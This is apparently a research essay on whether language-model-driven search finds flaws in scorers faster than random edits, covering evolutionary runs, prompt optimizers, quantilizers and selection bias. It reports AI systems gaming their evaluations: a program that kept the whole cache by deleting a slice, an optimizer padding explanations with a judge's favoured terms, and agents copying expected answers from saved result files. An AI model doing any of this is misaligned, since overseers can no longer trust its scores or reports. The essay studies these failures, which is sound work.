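`return np.argpartition(scores, -k)[-k:]`

The function `argpartition` reorders the positions so that the k highest-scoring ones come last. The slice `[-k:]` keeps those k and drops the rest. In two of four runs, the language model's edit removed the slice, so the program returned every position and the cache kept every token. The scorer measured accuracy on a sample of questions but didn't check how many tokens the candidate had kept.

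Poudel and colleagues ran the two winning programs on the full benchmark, with instructions to discard 88% of the cache. Both scored 95.6, while the model without any compression scored 95.7. The team found this suspicious, checked the tokens, and saw that neither program had discarded anything. After the team restored the slice, one program scored 68.2 and the other 27.0. The best honest rule from the same project scored 84.6.

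The exploit came back in a longer run of 1,500 iterations. The selection code lay outside the section that the model was supposed to edit, but only comments in the file marked the boundary, and the software didn't enforce it. By iteration 1,073, the run had produced a program that didn't use the exploit and scored 90.7 on the held-out stage of the scorer. At iteration 1,264, a program without the slice scored 95.6 and replaced it.

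In these runs, the exploit appeared three times in about 3,300 iterations, or roughly once per thousand. That total counts 500 iterations for each of the four shorter runs and the 1,264 that the longer run took to reach the exploit. A program that keeps the whole cache beats every legitimate program by a wide margin, so it should take the lead as soon as it appears. The real rate may be somewhat higher, because the paper doesn't give the iteration at which the exploit appeared in the two shorter runs. Even so, this is slow for a language model that supposedly goes straight to the exploit, since the exploit requires deleting just five characters.

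A random edit could plausibly do as well as the language model. Deleting the minus sign from the slice would nearly be enough. The slice would become `[k:]`, which drops k low-scoring tokens and keeps all the others. The target in the evolving runs was to remove 83% of the cache, but this version would keep 83%. If the program has 3,000 characters, deleting one at random has a 1 in 3,000 chance of removing that minus sign. Genetic programming that changes whole expressions has far fewer places to choose from, perhaps a few hundred, and could change the slice more often than the language model did.

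This comparison is uncertain because nobody ran the random edits and the language model was fairly small, Qwen3.5 with about 35 billion parameters. A stronger model might notice the unchecked budget and exploit it sooner. But Poudel and colleagues expect stronger reasoning models to be more likely to respect a boundary that the software doesn't enforce, which would make the exploit rarer in the longer run, though they didn't test this.

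### A judge's favourite words

Scorers can have biases as well as bugs, particularly when the scorer is a language model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of automatic prompt improvement for legal document review and code assessment. In the compliance tests, an agent decides whether a contract clause breaks a rule and explains its decision. A judge model then compares this explanation with one written by a human reviewer.

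The judge weighted certain standard terms heavily. The optimizer, another language model, changed the agent's prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble full of those terms. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the agent's precision in identifying defects stayed the same.

This case supports the view better than the missing slice does. Wahi says a typical run takes about five iterations. If this run was typical, the optimizer found wording that raised the judge's score within a handful of proposals. A random editor would have to pick such words from the whole language. If 20 words out of 50,000 could raise the score, only one random insertion in 2,500 would add one of them. Each word might raise the score a little on its own, so blind search could build up the preamble gradually, but not in five attempts.

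The optimizer worked from another model's diagnosis of failed cases, and those failures may have revealed which words the judge rewarded. Its speed could therefore come from reading feedback well rather than from prior knowledge of judges. That would still be an advantage over blind search, which can't read a diagnosis, but it would depend on the feedback the model receives.

The compliance pass rates of 23.1% and 80.0% seem to cover different sets of cases. Each test has fewer than 20 cases, and no single number of cases below 20 can produce both rates. 23.1% fits 3 out of 13, while 80.0% fits 8 out of 10 or 12 out of 15. Each rate comes from a single run, and Wahi says precision was unchanged but gives no numbers for it. The systems are internal, so outsiders can't repeat the test. A jump this large is unlikely to be pure chance, but its exact size is uncertain.

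Another incident in the same work comes closest to a model going straight to an exploit. In early tests, the agents could read files, and their workspace contained saved results from previous evaluations. An agent would list the directory, open these results, find the expected answer for the current case and copy it word for word. On a set of 47 contract cases, runs with this exploit scored 100%. The same agent scored 68.1% in a clean workspace without file access.

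One of the 47 cases was impossible to pass honestly because its answer key mistakenly required the agent to flag an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. The agents passed it anyway, which showed that they had cheated.

The copying took five steps in the right order, and the first four added nothing to the score by themselves. Wahi calls the exploit repeatable and reports perfect scores in the exploited runs of six test sets. The agents under evaluation used the exploit while answering the cases they received, so it didn't need a long search through thousands of candidates. All the models belong to a single family released in 2026, so the work is evidence about recent models but not about language models in general.

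The optimizer in an early version of the system also produced an exploit that looks like an accident. It was supposed to improve a judge that rated code from 1 to 5, and the score was the judge's average distance from reference ratings. The optimizer replaced the judge's entire rubric with a placeholder in square brackets, the kind writers use to stand for unchanged text. The judge then returned prose without any ratings. The surrounding software hid the failure by filling in a 3 for every rating. Because human ratings tended to lie near the middle of the scale, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the loop selected the prompt without a rubric as the winner.

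Nothing suggests that the optimizer knew about the default rating. Deleting the rubric at random would have had the same effect, and deletion is one of the simplest edits a blind searcher can make. An optimizer can exploit a scorer's defect without understanding it, as Wahi points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, because the loop keeps whatever scores well.

### Nobody ran the blind searcher

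The main objection to this view is that none of these reports tests blind search on the same scorer. The reports show that loops built on language models find flaws, but showing that these loops find them sooner would also require measuring how long random edits take. Most of the reports don't include the time the language model took either.

Frequent exploits can't replace such a measurement. An AlphaEvolve run can last several days and generate tens of thousands of programs, so users would see an exploit in most of their runs even if only 1 in 10,000 programs contained one.

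The reports are also a selective sample, because people seldom write up a flawed scorer that nobody exploited. Most recent accounts come from teams that were already using language models, so they describe exploits that language models found. Random mutation was finding bugs in physics simulators long before these models existed.

The objection weakens some cases more than others. It is strong for the missing slice, the deleted rubric and the overlong jailbreak, since a random deletion or repetition could produce each of them. It is also strong for the polygon, where an ordinary numerical search may have found the exploit. A direct comparison is hardly necessary for the list with a false length and the fake system override. A blind searcher would have to write a long, exact sequence with no credit for getting part of it right, so even a language model that needed 10,000 attempts would almost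 certainly find it first.

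## The view that plausibility keeps candidates near the intended solution

A false list length and a fake system override resemble things people have written before, but many exploits don't. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes simulated creatures that were supposed to evolve the ability to walk. The scorer rewarded speed, and the search produced bodies with large legs that fell over instead of walking. Other creatures gained free energy from errors in how the simulator handled collisions. An engineer asked to design a walking machine wouldn't draw a body that topples, so a model trained on engineers' designs should rarely propose one.

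Blind search might reach many flaws first because random edits aren't biased toward familiar solutions, as the model is. Suppose a leg can have any of 100 lengths and only the ten longest let the body win by falling. Choosing the length at random picks one of those ten once in ten attempts on average. A model trained on text about walking robots might pick one of them once in 10,000.

The model may also write better honest candidates, which an exploit would have to outscore.

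### A limit on the harm that selection can add

A formal version of the argument comes from work on how an AI system should choose its actions. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer in a 2016 workshop paper. MIRI's announcement of the paper, *New paper* (2015), describes the quantilizer as a compromise between copying a human and maximizing a score.

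A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks these actions by score and keeps the top-scoring ones that together make up a share q of the probability. It picks one of these at random, in proportion to its original probability. If q is 1, the quantilizer imitates the base distribution. As q shrinks towards zero, it approaches a maximizer that always takes the highest-scoring action.

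The actions it keeps had a total probability of q and now have a total probability of 1. Each one has therefore become 1/q times as likely, and all the others have become impossible. Now suppose that each action a does some harm c(a), zero or more, that the score ignores. If γ(a) is the action's probability in the base distribution and Q(a) is its probability under the quantilizer, then Q(a) is at most γ(a)/q, and

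Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a)c(a)

The expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, or 10 times for the top 10% and 100 times for the top 1%. This limit holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful.

In a program search, the base distribution is the distribution of programs that the language model writes. Suppose one in 100,000 of those programs is an exploit. A quantilizer that keeps the top 1% (q = 0.01) returns an exploit at most 1/q = 100 times as often, or once in 1,000 choices. If an exploit has the highest score of all the programs the model could write, a method that always found the highest-scoring program would return an exploit every time. The quantilizer's limit also applies to keeping the best of n independent samples, with n in place of 1/q.

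Harder selection raises the score but weakens this protection. Carey writes a candidate's true value as its score plus an unmeasured part. If the unmeasured part is never positive and averages at least −k over the base distribution, a quantilizer's expected true value is at least its expected score minus k/q. Under these assumptions, no strategy has a better guarantee than a quantilizer with a well-chosen q.

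Suppose scores follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1, and the average hidden loss is only 0.01.

| Share kept | Average score | Largest possible hidden loss | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| Top 10% | 1.8 | 0.1 | 1.7 |
| Top 1% | 2.7 | 1 | 1.7 |
| Top 0.1% | 3.4 | 10 | −6.6 |

The guarantee is highest, at about 1.9, for roughly the top 3%. Cutting the share further raises the average score slowly, but each tenfold cut multiplies the possible loss by ten. The last row is a worst case, in which all the harm in the base distribution is among the highest-scoring candidates. That could well happen with a flawed scorer, because exploits tend to get high scores.

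Language models make quantilizers easy to build in principle. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* points out that sampling from a suitably conditioned generative model is a natural way to build one. But it also argues that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful, and that the method takes a lot of compute for the advantage it brings. For example, drawing one candidate from the top 1% requires generating and scoring about 100, and a team that has done that will usually want the best one.

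### Where the guarantee fails

The limit is useful only if exploits are rare in the base distribution. Suppose one program in 20 exploits a flaw, and all of these programs outscore the rest. Exploits then make up half of the top 10% and all of the top 5%. This is within the limit, which allows exploits to be up to ten times as common in the top 10% as in the base distribution, and up to 20 times as common in the top 5%. Exploits are similarly common in the base distribution of an agent that opens a saved answer file whenever it finds one.

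Carey shows that the guarantee also requires an upper limit on the hidden part, which means a limit on how much the scorer can underrate a candidate. Suppose half of a model's programs cheat and are worth 10 points less than their scores, while the other half are unusually easy to maintain and are worth 10 points more. The hidden part averages zero across the base distribution, but if the cheating programs score higher, a quantilizer that keeps the top half keeps only those and loses 10 points. Test suites rarely give credit for code that is easy to maintain, so a scorer could well overrate some programs and underrate others.

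Repeated choices also weaken the limit. According to MIRI's announcement, ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, probably because the increases in probability multiply. A quantilizer that takes each action from the top half at most doubles that action's probability, but over 20 actions it can make a particular sequence about a million times as likely. An evolving search also selects repeatedly, and the hit rate can rise as survivors enter the prompt, so a limit calculated from the model's first proposals is a poor guide to its later ones.

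Carey also tested the idea in three simulated tasks with deliberately poor rewards. In one task, a car had to reach a finish line as soon as possible, but the reward measured how far to the right the car was at each step. A learning algorithm that maximized this reward kept the car on the right-hand hill without crossing the line. In another, a one-legged robot had to hop forward but earned its reward for leaning forward, and the maximizer made the robot lean until it fell. In a pinball game, the maximizer trapped the ball between two bumpers, where the ball could score points indefinitely.

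The quantilizers learned from the higher-scoring part of a collection of 380 to 3,835 recorded human attempts. They did better than the maximizers on the true goal in all three tasks. But a program that imitated all of the human play did somewhat better than the quantilizers in the car and pinball tasks. A quantilizer clearly beat imitation only in the hopping task, where it had to use the top 1% of attempts.

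Staying near human behaviour therefore accounted for most of the benefit in these tests, and choosing the attempts with the best flawed scores added little. The results also didn't follow the theory closely. The theory offered a guarantee only for Pinball, because the hidden part there was purely a penalty for using the bumpers.

### How far repeated edits wander

Researchers can test separately, without a scorer, whether a language model stays near ordinary programs. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had models edit a program 300 times in a row and accepted every valid edit. The programs controlled an agent on a grid and were written in a small language with conditions, loops, sensor checks and moves. For comparison, they ran an ordinary genetic programming operator that replaces a random part of the program with a randomly generated one.

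The study counted distinct programs and distinct skeletons, which keep a program's structure but ignore details such as whether the agent turns left or right. The random operator visited about 270 programs and 143 skeletons per chain. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite produced 150 chains from 50 differently worded prompts and three starting programs. The median chain visited only about ten skeletons, and 87% of the chains visited fewer than 20. Some chains ended up alternating between two programs.

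A model may therefore keep missing scorer exploits that need an unfamiliar structure, while random edits try many more structures. Trying fewer structures offers much less protection against exploits that need only a changed detail, because the model kept changing details and may try most of them in a small program.

The narrowness also depends heavily on the prompt. The instruction "Generate a program with a small mutation applied" led to an average of 1.7 skeletons in 30 repeated chains. "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications" led to 140, almost as many as the random operator. Most differences between prompts were hard to predict, and instructions with similar meanings sometimes had very different effects.

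Models differed just as much. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six programs and a single skeleton, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 301 programs and 225 skeletons, more structural variety than the random operator produced. Reasoning also widened the search for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the other model tested both ways. The study ran only one chain for each pairing of model and prompt, so the ranking of models is uncertain. But if reasoning generally widens the search, the protection from a narrow search will be weaker in the models that teams are most likely to use for hard problems.

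The small language of invented grid commands may exaggerate the effect, since models have seen far more Python. The chain also had no scorer, so it doesn't show what happens when selection favors unusual programs. Gurkan and colleagues suggest that selection pressure may help push a model out of the region where it would otherwise settle.

### Search near the best point so far

The experiments in *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (Redko, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) included a scorer. Language models and classical methods had 50 attempts each to minimize the same unknown functions. The models were given the allowed range of the inputs and the results of their earlier attempts, but not the function. The main classical method for comparison was CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that samples points from a cloud, then moves and reshapes the cloud according to the scores. It uses no knowledge of what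 a point means, so it is a blind search with feedback.

The table gives averages over three language models. Coverage is the share of the search range that a method probed within its 50 attempts.

| Functions | Language model's coverage | CMA-ES's coverage | Problems won by language model and CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random formulas, two inputs | 35% | 45% | 82 and 18 |
| Physical systems, two inputs | 22% | 71% | 40 and 60 |
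| Standard benchmark, two inputs | 26% | 37% | 26 and 22 |
| Standard benchmark, five inputs | 20% | 41% | 13 and 35 |

The language models had the lower average coverage in every group. The one large exception among the individual results was DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which covered 71% of the range on the random formulas, well above CMA-ES.

Redko and colleagues then gave each model ten randomly chosen points with their scores and asked for further proposals. The next proposal was always closer to the best of the ten points than to the most recent one. Asking the models to act as Bayesian optimizers, which deliberately explore uncertain regions, didn't stop this greedy behavior.

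A greedy search can miss a flaw in a distant corner of the range. If a simulator breaks down only when two settings are both extreme, a method that probes 71% of the range is more likely to find the flaw than one that probes 22%. But a greedy search helps when the score rises gradually towards the flaw. The language models did best on most of the random formulas, and Redko and colleagues think this is because those formulas had many local minima, so descending into any nearby one was enough.

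These were numerical test functions, for which a model's knowledge of code is of little use. The same study tested kernels, short programs that carry out one operation on a graphics processor. The models had relevant knowledge of kernels but relied on it too heavily. When asked for kernels for ten input sizes, they kept using the same few settings. For matrix multiplication, up to 78% of the generated kernels used one of three values. The usual settings could make a kernel up to 1.76 times slower than the best ones, but explicitly telling the models to pay attention to the input size made no measurable difference.

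Another kernel test compared the language models with MetaSchedule, a classical tool that mutates kernels, predicts which versions will be fast and measures those. The two were roughly even on the benchmark's usual input sizes, but on unusually small sizes MetaSchedule produced the faster kernel in 65% to 71% of cases, depending on the language model. The language models had at most five rounds per kernel, while MetaSchedule ran with its default settings, so the result doesn't show which method needs fewer candidates.

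Both tests compare language models with other search methods on the same scorer, which none of the reports of exploits did. The results are consistent with the idea that language models return to familiar solutions. But the tests measure how well each method solves the task, so they don't show how often either would exploit a flaw.

### What happens in a full evolutionary run

In a real search, the prompt keeps changing and selection can favor unusual programs. Pelleriti and colleagues collected such searches in EvoTrace, a dataset of 121 runs and 10,672 distinct programs. The runs used four evolutionary systems and five language models on six mathematical tasks and ten AtCoder problems, usually with 100 iterations each. A language model labelled every edit with one or more of nine types.

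The most frequent edits changed numbers, such as raising the number of restarts or slowing the cooling rate in simulated annealing, a search method that gradually accepts fewer bad moves. Edits that replaced a core part of the algorithm were rarer, but their odds of raising the score were 1.55 times those of other edits. The odds ratio for adding or removing an outside library was 3.58, but that figure comes from only 104 edits, and this was the only category in which the automatic labels failed a check against a human's labels.

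The models also restored lines that earlier edits had deleted. These made up about 30% of the lines a model added in the median run. In one run, the model changed a cooling rate from 0.99992 to 0.99988, restored the old value a few iterations later, then deleted and restored it again. The median gap between deletion and restoration was five iterations, and the share of restored lines grew over time in 118 of the 121 runs.

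The main text describes the restored lines as identical to the deleted ones, character for character. According to the appendix, however, the 30% also includes lines whose numbers had changed and lines that differed only in comments or spacing, so the share of exact repeats must be lower. Because Pelleriti and colleagues didn't run random edits for comparison, it is unclear how much of the repetition comes from the language model and how much from a loop that returns to the same parents.

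The median winning program was four edits away from the starting program on the AtCoder problems and six on the mathematical tasks. A single edit can rewrite a whole program, so four edits could still mean a large change. But the best AtCoder programs were also almost exactly as long as the starting programs, which suggests that the models mostly refined what they received.

Much of this refinement required no understanding of code. In one test, a language model picked out the adjustable numbers, usually about six, in a program taken from the middle of an evolutionary run. A standard statistical method then tried 24 settings for them. For 13 of 15 programs, the tuned version equalled or beat the best program from the whole run. In the most striking case, the tuned program scored 0.886, compared with 0.521 for the full run.

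Changing a number can be enough to exploit a flaw. A step size might push two points so close together that a checker counts them as one, or a longer running time might bring a slow program just under an unchecked limit. A language model that spends much of its budget adjusting numbers can find such flaws without writing anything unusual. A numerical search can find them too, without the computation a language model requires.

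Pelleriti and colleagues also replayed 36 moments at which a run had found a new best program, giving a language model the same prompt ten times for each. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but its new programs typically reached 76% of the original score. The prompt therefore seems to determine roughly how good the next program will be. If the same holds for exploits, a prompt that produced one exploit is likely to produce others that look different.

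### Ordinary code with a misleading score

EvoTrace also contains the most direct evidence against trusting a program just because it stayed close to a normal solution. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored the AtCoder programs on private tests, covering 30 combinations of system and problem. In nine of them, the public score had gone up while the private rating had gone down.

The text reports such losses on at least 30% of problems for two of the four systems, but the paper's own counts show three.

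| System | Combinations scored | Public score up, private rating down | Losses of more than 200 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| GEPA | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenEvolve | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 6 | 2 | 1 |

Six of the nine losses were below 70 rating points and may not matter much. The other three were 489, 1,610 and 1,995 points. With so few problems per system, the percentages are rough, and one more or fewer loss would move a system across the 30% line. The choice of problem seemed to matter more than the choice of system, since three of the four systems lost private rating on one of the ten problems.

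These losses may come from luck or from numbers tuned too closely to the public tests, rather than from loopholes. But they show that a search can stay near a reasonable starting program, make mostly small changes and still end up with a worse one.

Structural flaws can be just as close to normal code. In the memory-saving experiment, for example, the program with the missing slice still calls the right function on the right scores and returns a list of positions. Many working programs contain a line like that. The exploit appeared about once per thousand iterations, so its rarity doesn't protect a search that tries a thousand candidates. Rarity would protect against an exploit so strange that the model writes it once in a billion attempts.

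Training on human work doesn't make all exploits rare, because people write exploits too. Programmers hard-code an expected answer to get past a failing test, or catch every error and return a default value. A language model learns from this code, whether it was careless or a sensible temporary fix. It is therefore more likely than a blind search to write an `if` statement that recognizes a test case and returns the stored answer, and a flawed scorer may give that program the highest score in the run.

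The prior therefore prevents some exploits much more effectively than others. A search may go a long time without producing toppling bodies or extreme settings. It can still produce exploits that resemble a shortcut, a simplification or a forgotten check, and these are harder for a human reviewer to notice.

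## The view that the number of candidates matters more than who proposes them

On this view, any proposer that submits enough candidates to a weak scorer is likely to end up with a winner whose score is misleadingly high, because this can happen by chance even if the proposer knows nothing about scorers. The number of candidates and the quality of the scorer therefore matter much more than whether a language model or random edits produced the candidates.

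Suppose two systems write prompts, and every prompt from either system has the same true accuracy. One team tests ten prompts from the first system and another tests 100 from the second, each prompt on its own random questions. Ignoring ties, each of the 110 prompts is equally likely to get the highest score, so the second system has a 100 in 110 chance, or 91%, of producing the top scorer. Longer tests would shrink the gap between the two systems' best scores but leave the 91% unchanged. Comparing only the best scores therefore favors whichever system submits more candidates. That will often be blind search, because random edits take so little compute to generate.

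Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, simulated searches of different sizes and found that the winning candidate's score became more inflated as the number of candidates grew. They also tested real prompts for 11 language models on mathematics and law questions, and compared the winner's score with an estimate from their own method, SIREN. SIREN repeatedly splits a separate set of questions in half, uses one half to weight the prompts and scores them on the other. The winner's score was higher by an average of 1.0 to 3.1 percentage points, depending on the subject and the search method.

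Most of that gap probably isn't luck. SIREN's default weights give a prompt that scores ten points higher than another only about 1.1 times the weight, so its estimate is close to the average of all the prompts on the shortlist. When Zhang and colleagues compared each method with the fresh-data performance of its own selection rule, the winner's score was off by only 0.22 points on average and SIREN's estimate by 0.24. The shortlists held at most ten prompts and the tests had more than 1,000 questions, so luck could have only a small effect on the scores.

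### Instructions that a model rewrites for itself

Hu and Tang measured the effect of much smaller tests in loops where a language model improves its own instructions. The main runs used two versions of Qwen2.5, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The three tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77), and solving word problems (GSM8K).

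Each loop started from one sentence, such as "Classify the question." In each of 20 generations, the loop gave the model the current instruction and four of that instruction's mistakes, and the model wrote four new versions. The loop scored them on a fixed set of 16, 64 or 256 items and adopted the best one if it beat the current instruction. A separate set of 600 items gave the held-out score.

Hu and Tang wrote down their hypotheses before the runs started and repeated each setting with eight random seeds. They also ran loops, with five seeds, in which a 14-billion-parameter model wrote the instructions for the smallest model. The table gives averages in percentage points. Inflation is the final instruction's selection score minus its held-out score, and the real gain is its held-out score minus that of the starting sentence.

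| Task | Model doing the task | Model writing instructions | Inflation, 16 items | Inflation, 256 items | Real gain, 16 items | Real gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 1.5B | 1.5B | 17.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| TREC | 7B | 7B | 16.6 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| Banking77 | 1.5B | 1.5B | 13.2 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| GSM8K | 1.5B | 1.5B | 19.6 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| TREC | 1.5B | 14B | 22.3 | −0.8 | 26.1 | 32.8 |
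| Banking77 | 1.5B | 14B | 13.7 | 3.2 | −2.3 | 1.6 |
| GSM8K | 1.5B | 14B | 21.0 | 4.3 | −3.3 | 3.6 |

When the models wrote their own instructions, inflation was 13 to 20 points with 16 items and 1 to 5 points with 256. On Banking77, the loop with 16 items recorded a 12.5-point improvement while held-out accuracy fell slightly. The larger test also led to better instructions on TREC but made no clear difference to the real gain on GSM8K.

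With 16 items, switching the proposer to the 14B model nearly doubled the real gain on TREC. Inflation stayed about the same on Banking77 and GSM8K, and its rise on TREC was within the range of chance. The better proposer therefore wrote better instructions in some cases, but the loop's own score was no more trustworthy. This is good evidence for the view as it applies to luck, though both proposers were language models and Hu and Tang didn't test random edits.

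The evidence on the number of candidates is weaker, because every loop tried up to 80 candidates whatever the size of its test. In theory, the size of the test matters far more than the number of candidates. If all candidates are equally good and their errors are independent, the top score among four candidates tested on 16 items overstates accuracy by as much as the top score among about 30,000 candidates tested on 256 items.

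A small experiment on TREC divided 256 evaluations per generation among different numbers of candidates, so testing more candidates meant testing each on fewer items. The real gain was 16.7 points with one candidate tested on 256 items, 13.9 with two on 128 items each, 24.2 with eight on 32, and 14.6 with 16 on 16. With only two seeds for each split, these differences could easily be chance.

The loops also had few good changes to choose from. In separate runs, Hu and Tang scored every rewrite on the held-out items. On TREC, most first rewrites of the starting sentence helped. After the first generation, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current instruction, depending on the model and task, and the average rewrite lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points. The 14B model did no better, with 9% to 20% of its later rewrites helping.

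The optimizer's-curse formula, adjusted for acceptance, closely predicted the average overstatement in these runs. For changes that the loops accepted in the first generation, it predicted 9.0 points with 16 items, compared with an actual 9.1, and 3.8 points with 64 items, compared with an actual 3.2. The errors were larger in some individual settings. On Banking77 with 16 items, for example, the formula predicted 7.0 points and the actual overstatement was 12.9.

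### Stricter rules for accepting a change

If most proposals do harm and small tests can't detect it, a loop should benefit from requiring stronger evidence before accepting one. Hu and Tang compared greedy acceptance, which adopts any proposal with a measured gain, with three stricter rules.

- **McNemar's test** is a standard check of whether two sets of right and wrong answers differ by more than chance. At the usual 5% level, a change needs at least five more right answers out of 16, a measured gain of 31 points.
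- **Select-then-confirm** picks the best rewrite on half of the items and adopts it only if it also beats the current instruction on the other half.
- **The Bayes gate** uses an earlier pilot run to estimate how good proposals usually are, and shrinks each measured gain accordingly.

None of them beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. With 16 items, the Bayes gate ended 2.1 points lower in held-out accuracy on average, and select-then-confirm 1.6 points lower, although both differences could be due to chance. McNemar's test did much worse on TREC, losing 7.4 points with the 1.5B model and 12.3 with the 7B model. It accepted only three changes in 16 runs, compared with 41 for greedy acceptance.

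Yet the Bayes gate did help with single decisions. When Hu and Tang drew fresh items for each decision, greedy acceptance with 16 items lowered accuracy by an average of 0.47 points per decision, and the gate did 0.77 points better.

Reusing the same items may explain the difference, because when an instruction scores too high by luck, the next rewrite has to beat that inflated score. Consistent with this, later accepted changes with 16 items overstated their gains by 5.2 points, less than the 9.7 points the formula predicts for a fresh test.

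In a small test on TREC with three seeds, drawing new items every generation raised the number of accepted changes from 16 to 33 and lowered the real gain from 21.3 points to 14.4. The loops with new items also had fewer valid rewrites to choose from, so the new items may not be the only cause of these differences.

Correcting the reported gain is easier than improving the winner. Hu and Tang scored the first instruction and a late one on 64 items that the loop had never used. This removed the average bias and reduced the typical error of the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. It took 128 evaluations, a tenth of what a loop with 16 items uses to score its candidates.

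### The same gap in GEPA and MIPROv2

Hu and Tang found similar gaps in two widely used prompt optimizers. In GEPA, a language model studies failures in small batches and rewrites the instruction. Versions that do well on the batch go into a pool, and GEPA returns the one with the highest score on a fixed validation set. A 27-billion-parameter model wrote the instructions, and a 4-billion-parameter model followed them.

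The table compares runs that had each used 2,250 scored answers. Runs with larger validation sets use more of these answers on each version, so they can test fewer versions.

| Task | Validation items | Versions in the pool | Reported gain | Real gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 16 | 91 | 45.0 | 18.5 |
| TREC | 64 | 32 | 26.6 | 20.4 |
| TREC | 256 | 9 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| Banking77 | 16 | 91 | 22.5 | 3.7 |
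| Banking77 | 64 | 32 | 11.2 | 1.3 |
| Banking77 | 256 | 9 | 4.5 | 0.8 |

With 16 items, GEPA reported more than twice its real gain on TREC and six times its real gain on Banking77. But the instructions it returned were about as good as those from the larger sets. The wider search may have made up for the poorer measurements, which would be consistent with the simple model of luck.

A longer search seemed to increase the overstatement. An earlier group of runs with 16 items overstated gains by 19.6 points on TREC and 17.6 on Banking77 after 1,000 scored answers, and by 26.5 and 18.8 points after 2,250. The view predicts an increase, but individual runs varied by more than the difference.

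GEPA's real gains almost disappeared when it started from an already good instruction. With 16 items, the reported gain was 25 points on both tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 points on TREC and 4.1 on Banking77. Hu and Tang's own loop did no better from a good start. With 16 items and a newer Qwen model, its reported gain on TREC was 14.8 points, while held-out accuracy fell by 1.5 points.

MIPROv2 gives a cleaner test of the scorer because it writes its 16 instructions in advance and then searches among them. Runs with 16 and 256 validation items therefore had almost the same candidates. On TREC, the real gain was 11.4 points with the larger set and 5.8 with the smaller one, and the larger set did better with all five seeds. On Banking77, the smaller set showed a gain of 5.0 points for instructions that were really 1.6 points worse than the starting one. Because the candidates were nearly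 the same, the proposer can't explain either difference.

All these figures concern luck, because the selection and held-out items were marked by the same rules, so an exploit would have raised both scores. The experiments therefore support the view that the scorer's precision determines how much luck inflates a result, but they don't compare how quickly different proposers find a loophole.

### 6,000 random programs against ten from a language model

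*Semantic Synthesis over Brute-Force Search* (Shrestha, Timofte and Ignatov, 2026) compared blind search with language models on the same scorer. The candidates were short programs that alter images, for example by cropping, flipping or recoloring them, before a neural network learns from them. Such changes, known as augmentation, can help a network recognize new images.

Full training takes too long to repeat thousands of times, so the scorer trained a network for one epoch, a single pass through the training images, and measured its accuracy. Shrestha and colleagues then retrained the ten best candidates from each proposer for 20 epochs. The image sets were CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs of 10 and 100 kinds of object, and SVHN, which contains street photographs of house numbers.

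The brute-force search sampled 6,000 programs per image set, each combining one to three operations from a fixed list with random settings. Two language models for code, OlympicCoder-7B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, wrote ten programs each. The team also fine-tuned both models on pairs of programs, training them to turn a program with a lower one-epoch score into one with a higher score. The fine-tuned models wrote 270 programs each, but most of their first training examples came from the brute-force search, so their results depended on more candidates than the ones they wrote.

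The table gives the best accuracy in percent after one epoch and after 20. For comparison, it includes TrivialAugment, a standard method that applies one random operation to each image, and training without augmentation.

| Proposer | Candidates | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 6,000 | 61.2 → 81.2 | 26.0 → 50.3 | 88.7 → 93.9 |
| OlympicCoder | 10 | 47.1 → 87.3 | 16.3 → 54.4 | 82.7 → 94.2 |
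| OlympicCoder, fine-tuned | 270 | 59.0 → 86.3 | 24.5 → 48.7 | 89.4 → 95.4 |
| Qwen | 10 | 51.4 → 81.4 | 16.5 → 58.3 | 73.1 → 93.6 |
| Qwen, fine-tuned | 270 | 59.7 → 88.8 | 24.6 → 49.1 | 90.6 → 95.9 |
| No augmentation | 1 | 58.3 → 76.6 | 23.5 → 43.4 | 85.8 → 93.5 |
| TrivialAugment | 1 | 46.7 → 80.4 | 15.2 → 48.1 | 83.1 → 94.7 |

After one epoch, brute force led on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. After 20 epochs, the best program from a language model beat it by 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 8.0 on CIFAR-100 and 1.9 on SVHN. The language models had four groups of finalists and brute force only one, which gave them more chances to produce the overall winner. This advantage matters little on CIFAR-10, where three of the four groups beat brute force by more than five points. But on CIFAR-100, brute force beat both fine-tuned models. Every result comes from a single training run, so the small differences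 on SVHN may be due to chance.

### Why the early leaders fell behind

Shrestha and colleagues attribute much of the result to the number of candidates. They argue that the highest of 6,000 noisy scores tends to belong to a program that the scorer badly overrates. A model that writes only ten programs is less exposed to this problem. If this fully explained the result, it would strongly support the view.

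They also measured how well the one-epoch score predicted accuracy after 20 epochs, using rank correlation, where 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. Across the 41 to 43 programs retrained for each image set, the correlation was 0.76 on SVHN, −0.02 on CIFAR-10 and 0.02 on CIFAR-100.

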